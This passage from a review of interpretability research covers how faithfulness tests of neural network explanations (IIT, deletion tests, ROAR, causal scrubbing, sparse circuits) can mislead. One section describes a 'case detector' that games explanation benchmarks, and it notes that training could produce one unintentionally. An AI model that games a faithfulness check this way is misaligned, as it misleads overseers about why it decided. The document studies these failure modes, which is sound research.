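with the output A + B + C + 2. The aligned part is A. On x = 1 the output is 3 + 3 − 3 + 2 = 5, which is correct. If we take A from x = 2, the output is 6 + 3 − 3 + 2 = 8, which is what 3x + 2 gives for x = 2. Both accuracy and interchange accuracy are perfect.

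But B passes the same test. We could say that the answer comes from A while B and C cancel, or from B while A and C cancel. We can't use interchange accuracy on A to decide between these accounts.

Gupta and colleagues' remedy, strict IIT, also swaps parts that nobody aligned and penalises any change in the answer. If U is such a part, the extra loss is

the sum over pairs (b, s) of the difference between swap(N, b, s, U) and the correct answer to b.

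In the example, taking B from x = 2 changes the output from 5 to 8, so this loss would push B towards having no effect. The researchers found that in networks trained with plain IIT, some parts outside the alignment had large effects on the output, although they should have had none. These effects were much smaller in networks trained with strict IIT.

Many researchers look for circuits, small parts of a network that they claim carry out a behaviour, but they usually can't check a claim because nobody knows the true circuit. InterpBench provides known circuits to check against. It is a set of 86 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, trained with strict IIT to implement those circuits. For 85 of them the circuit comes from a short program, and for the other it is one that researchers had found in GPT-2, an older language model. Existing software can compile such programs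 directly into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network. The models trained with strict IIT have weights much more like those of ordinary ones.

Because Gupta and colleagues knew the correct circuits, they could rank five automatic methods for finding them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, whereas an earlier comparison of the two had been unclear. Here, training for faithfulness helps inspection by giving researchers networks on which to test their tools before using them on networks not trained this way. However, the networks are tiny, and each does one task. Strict IIT is also imperfect, because an unaligned part can still add a constant to the output as long as swapping it changes nothing.

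### Alignments that fit almost any network

Researchers also use interchange interventions on trained networks to test whether a network already follows some procedure. They can't expect each variable in the procedure to have its own set of activations, because networks tend to spread information over many activations. So they search for an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, reverse the function, and run the rest of the network. Unlike IIT, which trains the network under a fixed alignment, this search trains the map and leaves the network unchanged, usually with interchange accuracy as the training target.

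The map is normally a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, *any* algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of *any* network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that for every possible answer each layer has some setting that produces it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

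The proof uses the fact that activations which differ for every input also identify the input. A complex enough map can therefore identify the base and source inputs, look up the algorithm's answer for them, and change the activations so that the network only has to read out that answer.

Their experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights. One model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy both before and after that point.

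If we allow only linear maps, such as rotations, we may miss variables that a network stores in some other form, but if we allow every map, the test can't fail. Researchers haven't agreed on how to choose a point in between. They had the same unresolved argument about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a property by itself.

The experiments also suggest how to address this problem. When the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, its interchange accuracy was low. Results for linear maps also tracked the model's progress on the task much more closely than results for flexible maps did. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, though they admit they can't formally justify this preference.

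Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. In their view, a network carries out an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map exists, because the map would let someone control the network. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried, and an algorithm linked to the network by a contrived map is unlikely to do that. The restriction on maps should therefore depend on what we want to predict, and it may differ between kinds of system. That seems right to me as a standard for explanations, but it means that the test becomes success on new kinds of input instead of interchange accuracy on familiar ones.

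*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) still uses a flexible map, trained by swapping activations between prompts that have some feature and prompts that don't. By Geiger, Harding and Icard's standard, such a map must work on prompts unlike those it was trained on before we can trust it.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the maps to linear ones is not enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from the absurd hypothesis that a language model picks a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman". A linear map can make a model appear to do this, even though no competent model does.

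In an example with invented numbers, activation g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and no later layer uses it. Another activation, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so n is −0.5 for each. Suppose we take the direction halfway between g and n, and replace only the position of "man" along it with that of "woman". This adds 1 to both g and n, which raises n to 0.5, so the model writes "are".

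The swap used a difference in gender to change the number activation, although the model itself never connects gender and number. On ordinary sentences, the coordinate that the swap leaves unchanged cancels this effect, much as B and C cancel in the 3x + 2 network. *Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs well enough and another controls the output, even if the two directions are unrelated.

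The claim about gender and verbs is implausible, but the same thing happened with a claim that people had taken seriously. Researchers had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, has a variable for the carry in addition, such as the 1 carried into the tens column in 27 + 64. Rotations had failed to find this variable. A slightly more flexible linear map succeeded, in the sense that swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

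Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after removing two random dimensions. The swaps could control the answer through the mapped dimensions, but the model hardly needed them to add. This test isn't quite conclusive, because language models can sometimes make up for a missing part, but it provides a check that interchange accuracy alone doesn't.

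### What a high score proves after training

Training a network with IIT avoids one of these problems. The researcher fixes the alignment in advance, so the alignment map cannot perform the computation credited to the network. But training adjusts the weights to raise the same score that is supposed to be evidence of faithfulness.

Goodhart's law is less of a problem here than with many measures. A low leakage score is only a sign that concepts represent what their labels describe. Interchange accuracy over all pairs directly measures the causal claim that the output responds to these activations as the procedure specifies, and training the model to satisfy that claim does not make it less true.

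Interchange accuracy can mislead people who read too much into it. In the digit puzzle, IIT without swaps between positions had the highest interchange accuracy on the training images (99.47%) and the lowest on the test images (16.88%). A developer who tested it on held-out images like the training images would probably have seen nothing wrong. The score also covers only the aligned activations. In the 3x + 2 network, it is perfect even though the answer could equally well be attributed to activations elsewhere.

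Better evidence comes from tests that the training didn't include. For a network trained with plain IIT, swapping unaligned parts is one such test, and it exposed real faults. Strict IIT trains on these swaps, so they aren't a separate test for its networks. In another kind of test, Huang and colleagues averaged the 16 activations for each letter over many words, then used the averages to spell out words the model had never seen, such as "stressed". The model handled these words well, which would have been very unlikely if the slots had held something other than letters.

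The score is also easy to attach to the wrong explanation. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) uses IIT to train a system that explains, in sentences, the decisions of a classifier for images with text, without changing the classifier. A small language model receives the classifier's activations and writes an explanation, and a copy of the classifier's last layers has to reach the original decision from the language model's output. Interchange interventions train this copy to respond to swaps as the original does. The system beat other methods on the researchers' own measure of faithfulness, and in most cases training with the interchange loss worked better than training only to copy the classifier's decisions.

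They also prove that the trained system is a causal abstraction of the classifier if the losses reach their ideal values. But the copy receives the language model's scores for every word in its vocabulary, added up over the whole explanation, rather than the sentences themselves. Those scores can carry far more information than the words on the page. The language model also learned what to write from explanations by people, who couldn't see how the classifier worked. The swaps can therefore match perfectly even when the sentence gives a reason that the classifier never used.

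## Deletion tests, and models trained so that the tests are valid

Interchange interventions change activations inside a network. A simpler intervention changes the input instead, and researchers often use it to test explanations that rank a text's words by importance. If the top-ranked words produced the prediction, deleting them should change it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. If p is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, then for any rationale

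comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on it, and *low* sufficiency, because the prediction depends on little else. Suppose a model classifies "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" as positive with probability 0.90. The table uses invented numbers to compare two one-word rationales.

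| Rationale | p without it | Comprehensiveness | p with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "plot" | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

"Wonderful" is the better explanation on both scores. DeYoung and colleagues test a ranking of all the words by taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn as the rationale and averaging the results.

On film reviews, ranking words by attention weight gave a comprehensiveness of 0.129, compared with 0.058 for a random ranking. LIME, which alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output, reached 0.187. The attention ranking agreed better than LIME's with the evidence people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), so the more plausible ranking looked less faithful. The comparison favours LIME a little, because LIME builds its explanations by altering the text,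 as the test does.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Deleting "wonderful" from "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" leaves a broken sentence that people don't write, so the model's confidence may drop because the sentence is broken and not because "wonderful" is gone.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of a set of photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in this way got 63.53% right. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

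Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

By this test, several popular methods were no better than choosing pixels at random.

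ROAR tests a new network, while the explanations describe the old one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Their artificial example shows how the two networks can differ. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label. They ranked the other 12 as most important, which should be the worst possible explanation. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those 12 features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

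Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, but the original model did rely on the 12 "useless" features. All 16 features in their example contain the same source of noise, and the best linear fit uses those 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it. ROAR correctly identified which features contain information about the label, but a faithful explanation has to describe the model rather than the data.

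*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that an explanation can get a better ROAR score after losing information about the model. The researchers blurred maps of pixel importance without using the model or the image, so the blurring could not add information about either. In 76 of 81 comparisons, the blurred map scored better than the original. Blurring makes the removed pixels clump together, and a clump hides more of an object than scattered pixels do. On photographs of birds, removing a random rectangle covering half the picture cut accuracy to 28%, while removing a random half of the pixels left it at 71%.

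Leakage is also a risk. The explanation method may choose different pixels for different classes, so the new network can predict the class from the pattern of missing pixels, much as a rationale model's predictor can predict it from the selector's choices.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, asked how high they could push the ERASER scores without improving any explanation. They kept the original model and the original method for highlighting words, and added a *case detector*, a second network that recognises three kinds of input:

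- If the input is a complete text, the original model answers as usual.
- If the input contains only the highlighted words for some label, the system gives that label a probability of 1.
- If the input is a text with the highlighted words removed, the system gives the original label a probability of 0.

The detector works because texts with words deleted are easy to tell from complete ones. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each highlighting method, using the original texts, the highlights alone, and the texts without their highlights.

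They reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better on both scores, which then add up to at most 1. In the example above, the full sentence gets 0.90, so comprehensiveness can reach 0.90 if the model's output drops to 0 without the rationale, and sufficiency can reach 0.10 if the output rises to 1 on the rationale alone.

The table gives their results for film reviews, with the top 10% of words highlighted. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from blank to the real text.

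| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness | With detector | Sum of both scores | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the average sum rose from 0.05 to 0.88, and LIME with a detector reached the maximum of 1.00. The system's score on the task itself didn't change on either dataset.

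These explanations are no more faithful than before, because the system still gives the same prediction and highlights the same words for any complete review. It behaves differently only on reviews with words deleted, which no user would submit. Even the random highlights, which are chosen without using the model, score twice as high with a detector as LIME's highlights do without one.

The scores are still accurate in one sense, since removing the highlighted words does destroy this system's confidence. But we can't infer from this why the system made its original prediction, because it handles complete and incomplete texts by different rules.

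Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, the separately trained predictor that exposed the one-pixel codes in rationale models. They had a model classify each film review from the full text, then highlighted the words most typical of the predicted class in the training data. The model was 92.5% accurate. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy from ten highlighted words and 92.4% from a hundred. Both drops were below the researchers' 10% threshold, so EVAL-X detected no encoding. These rationales depend on nothing in the model except its final answer. EVAL-X can detect a code made of punctuation but misses rationales whose words were chosen to fit a prediction the model had already made.

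No honest developer would build the case detector, and Hsia and colleagues don't show that anyone has cheated on a leaderboard this way. But training could produce a similar detector without anyone intending it. If comprehensiveness were part of the loss, a network could lower the loss by learning to recognise texts with missing words, and a detector trained to do this needed only three passes through the data.

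### When a high score is mostly error

A simple formula helps to explain when choosing the highest score is safe:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, such as a faithfulness score, G is the goal, such as actual faithfulness, and ξ is the error. Suppose G and ξ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If M is 4, what should we expect G to be? Nothing distinguishes G from ξ in this set-up, so on average each contributes half, and the expected value of G is 2. In general,

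expected G = M × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of ξ).

If the error's standard deviation is only 0.5, its variance is 0.25, and a measured 4 implies an expected 4 × 1/1.25 = 3.2.

So with normal errors, the best score overestimates G, but a higher score still means a higher expected G, even though the correlation between M and G shrinks towards zero as we look only at higher and higher scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

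This breaks down when large errors are more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an error that follows a power law, under which huge values are rare but not negligible. A score of 10 means an error of at least 9. As the developer raises the required score, the expected goal first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the value that choosing at random would give. Among the high scorers, M and G can even be negatively correlated.

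They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. Its measure underestimated how quickly the user's tastes would drift towards whatever the system showed. Over 100,000 settings of the system, the measured and true values had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest measured value, 61,099, had a true value of 986. The best true value available was 56,539.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one of their examples, errors tend to be large where the goal is low, so selecting for a high measure drives the goal towards its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when large errors are rarer, because extreme errors then occur mostly when the goal is very low. In one setting, doubling an already high threshold for the measure cuts the expected goal to a quarter. With a thinner tail of errors, the same change cuts it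 to an eighth.

These results don't apply directly to comprehensiveness, which cannot exceed 1, but the case detector has a similar effect. For random highlights, G is about zero, so nearly all of the 0.77 is ξ. Few networks would have such an error by accident, but a search for the highest score would favour those that have it.

### Training with masked words

A developer can use training to make ξ smaller instead of rewarding a high M. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) does this for the error that comes from unfamiliar inputs. It starts from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in words hidden by a placeholder symbol, the *mask*. Usually only about 15% of the words were hidden in that training, and further training for a particular task tends to erase what the model learned about the mask.

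Their procedure, *masked fine-tuning*, changes only this further training. It leaves half the texts in each batch complete. For each of the others, it draws a share between 0% and 100% and masks about that share of the words at random. The model has to predict the right label for both the complete and the masked texts. The loss doesn't include explanations, so nothing in training favours one set of highlighted words over another.

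Deletion tests can then use the model itself, with no retraining:

1. Rank the words and mask the top 10%.
2. Rank the remaining words again and mask the next 10%, and so on until nothing is left.
3. Compare the model's performance at each step with its performance when the same number of random words are masked.

The score is the area between the two curves. Ranking again at each step matters because different words in a text can provide the same evidence. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", neither word may seem important until the other is deleted.

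Madsen and colleagues tested masked fine-tuning on 16 datasets. It did not reduce performance on complete texts, though it needed roughly twice as many passes through the data, and some runs on two artificial datasets did not converge. When every word was masked, ordinarily trained models did worse than guessing the most common class, a clear sign that the masks disrupted their predictions. Models with masked fine-tuning matched that baseline.

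Masking the most important words differs from masking words at random, so they also checked whether the deletion tests produced unusual activations. They compared the model's activations on each masked text with its activations on randomly masked texts. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs were familiar to the model, because a statistical test of this kind can only detect unfamiliar ones.

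The table shows scores in percentage points on two tasks, judging the sentiment of sentences and answering questions about artificial stories. A negative score is worse than random.

| Method | How it ranks words | Sentiment | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, signed | Sensitivity to a tiny change, times the input | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient | Sensitivity to a tiny change | 12.2 | 28.5 |
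| Leave-one-out, absolute | Size of the change when one word is masked | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | Drop in the prediction when one word is masked | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | Searches for the masking order with the best score | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Signed leave-one-out can mask the words that support a prediction and keep those that oppose it, which may push the model to the opposite answer. The absolute version doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of words, so comparing the two versions isn't quite fair. The two best methods also find their explanations by masking words, so part of their advantage comes from using the same operation as the test.

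### What the masking does not settle

Beam search looks for the explanation that scores best on the deletion test itself. Zhou and Shah's *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) proposed this, arguing that every such score has a search procedure that finds the explanation with the best value. The paper recommends using these explanations, which did about as well as LIME or better in a range of evaluations. Searching for an explanation is much safer than training the model on the score, because the search can't alter the model and so can't build a case detector. But the search can still exploit oddities in how the model treats particular combinations of missing words. A high score therefore confirms that the search worked, but another test is needed to show that the explanation is faithful in some broader sense.

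Masked fine-tuning doesn't rule out a case detector either. Masks are easy to recognise, so a developer who later trained the same model to raise its comprehensiveness score could teach it to react to them. The test stays informative because the model hasn't been trained to do well on it.

Hsia and colleagues raise a deeper doubt about all such repairs. Even if the model has seen many masked texts, a masked text is still not the text whose prediction we want to explain. Madsen and colleagues compare their training to learning two tasks at once, one with masks and one without. A network could in principle learn somewhat different procedures for the two tasks, and the deletion test would then give us information about the procedure for masked texts instead of the one we want to explain. Random masking gives the network no particular reason to learn separate procedures, but nobody has shown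 that it doesn't learn them.

We also can't say how much more faithful the explanations became, because the test is invalid without masked fine-tuning, so there is no fair "before" score. Madsen and colleagues compare their results with a version of ROAR, but that version leaks the label and tests different models. On the sentiment task, gradient rankings scored 26.1 in that version, against 40.4 for their method, on a scale adjusted for the best possible ranking.

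The main benefit for an overseer is that the tested model is the one in use. A bank could check whether the words its loan model is said to rely on affect that model's decisions. But the bank would have to plan for this before training, and it would learn only which words matter. For example, a deletion test can show that the word "Iran" lowers a film's rating, but not what the network did with the word.

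Madsen and colleagues built their method for text classifiers and left models that generate text to later work. Guide Labs trained one such generative model, Steerling-8B, on text with hidden tokens, so inputs with such gaps resemble its training data.

Another follow-up, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), also trains with random masking and extends the method to images and time series. During the test, it removes only a random part of the highlighted input, and never more than it masked in training. To check the score, the researchers degraded working explanation methods by known amounts, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. Their score recovered that ranking better than earlier scores did, whereas an ordinary deletion score sometimes ranked random explanations above correct ones. However, F-Fidelity gives up part of the earlier method's advantage by fine-tuning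 and testing a copy of the model, so, as with ROAR, the result may not hold for the original model.

Researchers still use deletion tests on ordinary language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores explanations of the open model families Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by deleting whole sentences from the input. On two datasets, its method won all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 11%. Deleting a sentence leaves more natural text than deleting a word, so it probably confused the models less. But some confusion remains, and the score can't separate its effect from that of the lost information.

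## Sparse transformers and circuits checked after training

Many researchers try to find out how an ordinary network processes text by looking inside it for the circuit responsible. This is faithfulness by inspection, because nobody trained the network to contain a readable circuit.

### Testing a circuit by ablation

The basic test is *ablation*, which means switching off part of a network by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts. A circuit is *sufficient* if the model behaves as before when researchers ablate everything else, and *necessary* if the behaviour breaks down when they ablate the circuit.

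Here is an example with invented numbers. A model reads "when mia was at the park," and must continue with "she" or "he". Activation A is 1 for female names and −1 for male names, and activation B is 2 for female names and −2 for male names. Both average zero over an equal mix of female and male names. The model adds A and B, and writes "she" if the total is above zero. A researcher who has noticed only A claims that A is the circuit.

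| Test on "mia" | A | B | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | She |
| Ablate everything except A | 1 | 0 | 1 | She |
| Ablate A | 0 | 2 | 2 | She |
| Take A from "rita" and B from "leo" | 1 | −2 | −1 | He |

A is sufficient, because the model still gives the right answer when B is fixed at its average value. But A isn't necessary, because B gives the right answer by itself. The researcher has missed a second route to the answer, and a test of sufficiency alone would not have revealed it.

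The last row is a step in *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test that the safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a claim about a network implies that certain activations can take their values from other inputs without changing the behaviour. The test has four steps:

1. Write down which activations matter and what each one represents.
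2. Replace each activation that matters with its value on another input that should give it the same meaning. If A represents gender, its value for "rita" should work as well as its value for "mia".
3. Replace the activations that supposedly don't matter with their values on a random input.
4. Compare the model's performance with its normal performance.

If the claim is right, performance should barely change. In the example, half the random names are male, so the model gets about half of the "mia" cases wrong. Mean ablation did not reveal this because it sets B to a neutral value that never contradicts A. Interchange interventions also swap activations, but usually to check that the answer changes as predicted.

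In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present causal scrubbing as a way to quantify how well an interpretation explains a behaviour. The score means more when the interpretation is specific, because an interpretation in which every activation matters and no two inputs are equivalent allows no activations to be swapped and passes automatically.

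*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six published circuits for whether they preserve the behaviour they are meant to explain, whether that behaviour is confined to them, and whether they contain anything unnecessary. Circuits built into models by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

### Explanations that barely depend on the model

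A faithful explanation of a network should change if we scramble the network's weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image networks using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a prediction. Some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, drew nearly the same map after the researchers replaced many of the network's learned weights with random ones. The maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which are in the image regardless of what the network has learned.

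Maps made from plain gradients did change with the weights, so the result is evidence against particular methods, not against inspection in general. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can depend on the weights and still give a wrong picture of how the network uses a pixel.

A more recent comparison is with *sparse autoencoders*. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express the model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each pattern will stand for one concept.

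*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that kept part of the network frozen at random values. One test replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the predictions suffered. Versions with a frozen random dictionary of patterns did only modestly worse. Versions whose patterns could move slightly from their random starting points during training closely matched the fully trained autoencoders and sometimes beat them. Another test used five patterns at a time to detect a property of the text, and the frozen versions were only 3–8% behind.

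These baselines are not wholly random, because the rest of each autoencoder still learned from the model's activations. But a nearly random dictionary scores about as well as a trained one, so we can't use these scores to judge whether the trained patterns are meaningful. A researcher can still test a single pattern by changing it and watching the output, as Anthropic's researchers did with the activations for Texas.

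### Several circuits for one behaviour

In the pronoun example, a researcher who tested only for sufficiency could report A as the circuit, and another could report B. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in small networks that had learned simple logical functions, where they could check every candidate explanation. In all the cases tested, more than one explanation fitted. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the tests of causal abstraction.

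One reply is to require more kinds of evidence, as a framework that Méloux and colleagues refer to does. This works in the pronoun example, where neither A nor B alone passes a test of necessity as a complete explanation, but the two together do. It may work less well in larger networks. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites a finding that a single task in a large language model can have several structurally different circuits that all count as faithful.

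Another reply is that we don't need a unique explanation if each candidate predicts what the model will do. That may be enough for someone who wants to control the model, but not for an overseer who wants to know whether an acceptable or an unacceptable reason led to a decision.

### Training with most weights at zero

Circuits would be easier to find and check if networks had fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI to have few connections. After each training update, an algorithm keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes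 the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

This training forces the network to be sparse and otherwise rewards it only for predicting Python code. It doesn't use named concepts, marked rationales or a causal model written in advance. Researchers still have to inspect a given circuit after training to judge whether it is a faithful explanation.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they *pruned* the model, which means searching for the smallest set of parts that can still do it. The parts, or *nodes*, are as small as single neurons, and each nonzero weight between two nodes is an *edge*. The search looks for nodes to keep that minimise

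task loss + k × number of nodes kept,

where k sets the price of each extra node. Nodes left out stay at their average value. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which is what a model gets if it always gives the right continuation a probability of 86%.

At any given task loss, circuits from the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a *dense* model (an ordinary one, in which almost all weights are nonzero) that predicted code about equally well. Ablating the few nodes in a sparse model's circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were also necessary.

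Another sparse model did less well on this second test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted a circuit of 20 neurons for each of 16 prompts. On average, the circuits gave the expected next word about the same probability as the full model. Ablating a circuit typically cut that probability to 12% of its original value. In one check, ablating 11 random neurons left it almost unchanged. But for five of the prompts, more than 20% of the original probability remained after the circuit was ablated, which suggests that the model had other routes to the word, like B in the pronoun example.

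### How one model closes a string

The clearest of OpenAI's circuits decides whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an *attention head*, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each earlier token has a *key*, which helps determine how much attention it gets, and a *value*, which is the information that the head copies. The circuit works like this:

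1. At the opening quotation mark, one neuron is positive for either kind of mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. The attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron as its value. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value makes it close with a single one.

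The head also computes a *query* from the current token and compares it with the keys. The query in this circuit seemed constant, so Gao and colleagues fixed it at one number for all the training text. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation, but not exact.

The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them, so the components may have other functions on other text. Some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not.

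A second circuit gives better evidence of faithfulness because researchers used it to predict mistakes before anyone had seen them. It determines whether the model ends a list with one square bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the same two brackets are among 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, and we would expect the model to write only one closing bracket by mistake.

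The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also caused the opposite error in the sparse model by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. These tests go beyond the examples used to find the circuit, which is what Geiger, Harding and Icard ask of a good explanation.

However, the researchers had to tidy the bracket circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two activations to compensate. They warn that this step can hide complexity if used carelessly. They interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

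### Circuits that pruning creates

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Activations that should mean the same thing were interchangeable for some tasks but not for others. In early trials, a test that replaced supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs was also much harder to pass than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than help it.

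*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a forum post, describes a replication on small models trained on children's stories. The replication mostly confirms that sparse models have smaller circuits, but it also suggests that these circuits can be unfaithful to the model. Pruning found a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which "when leo went to the woods," should be followed by "is", or by "when" if the name is female. With about 30 nodes, the circuit got more than 95% of cases right. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

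Nothing in the full model's training favoured the nonsensical rule. Choosing which nodes to delete is a kind of training, and it can produce a computation that the original model never performed. Goodhart's law applies here to the search for an explanation rather than to the model's training. Pruning optimises task loss and circuit size, so a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence that the model performs the task the way the circuit does.

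In other examples, pruning changed what parts of the network did. In one model, an attention head normally picks out the name in the sentence, but after pruning it attends equally to every word. The pruned circuit works only because the remaining values are close to zero everywhere except on the name. In another circuit, a node that was positive for male names in the full model became negative for female names after pruning.

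The most informative test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so the model could either match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 89% of the time when the names had opposite genders and 81% when they had the same gender, so it was mostly using the first name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those circuits used the second name instead and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

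The replication set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their average because this gave smaller circuits. Its author now thinks averages might have been more faithful, but would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The author blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising.

A commenter on the post suggests making the deletions adversarial. If two activations cancel, pruning can delete both and lose nothing, even if each has a large effect. An adversary that chooses which of the unwanted nodes to delete could remove only one of the pair and expose the problem. The adversary needs limits, or it could break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

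Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested sparse models without extracting circuits. They set one weight to zero, looked at which predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "before a closing quotation mark". If L is the normal loss, L_off is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies, then

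recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L) / (L_off − L).

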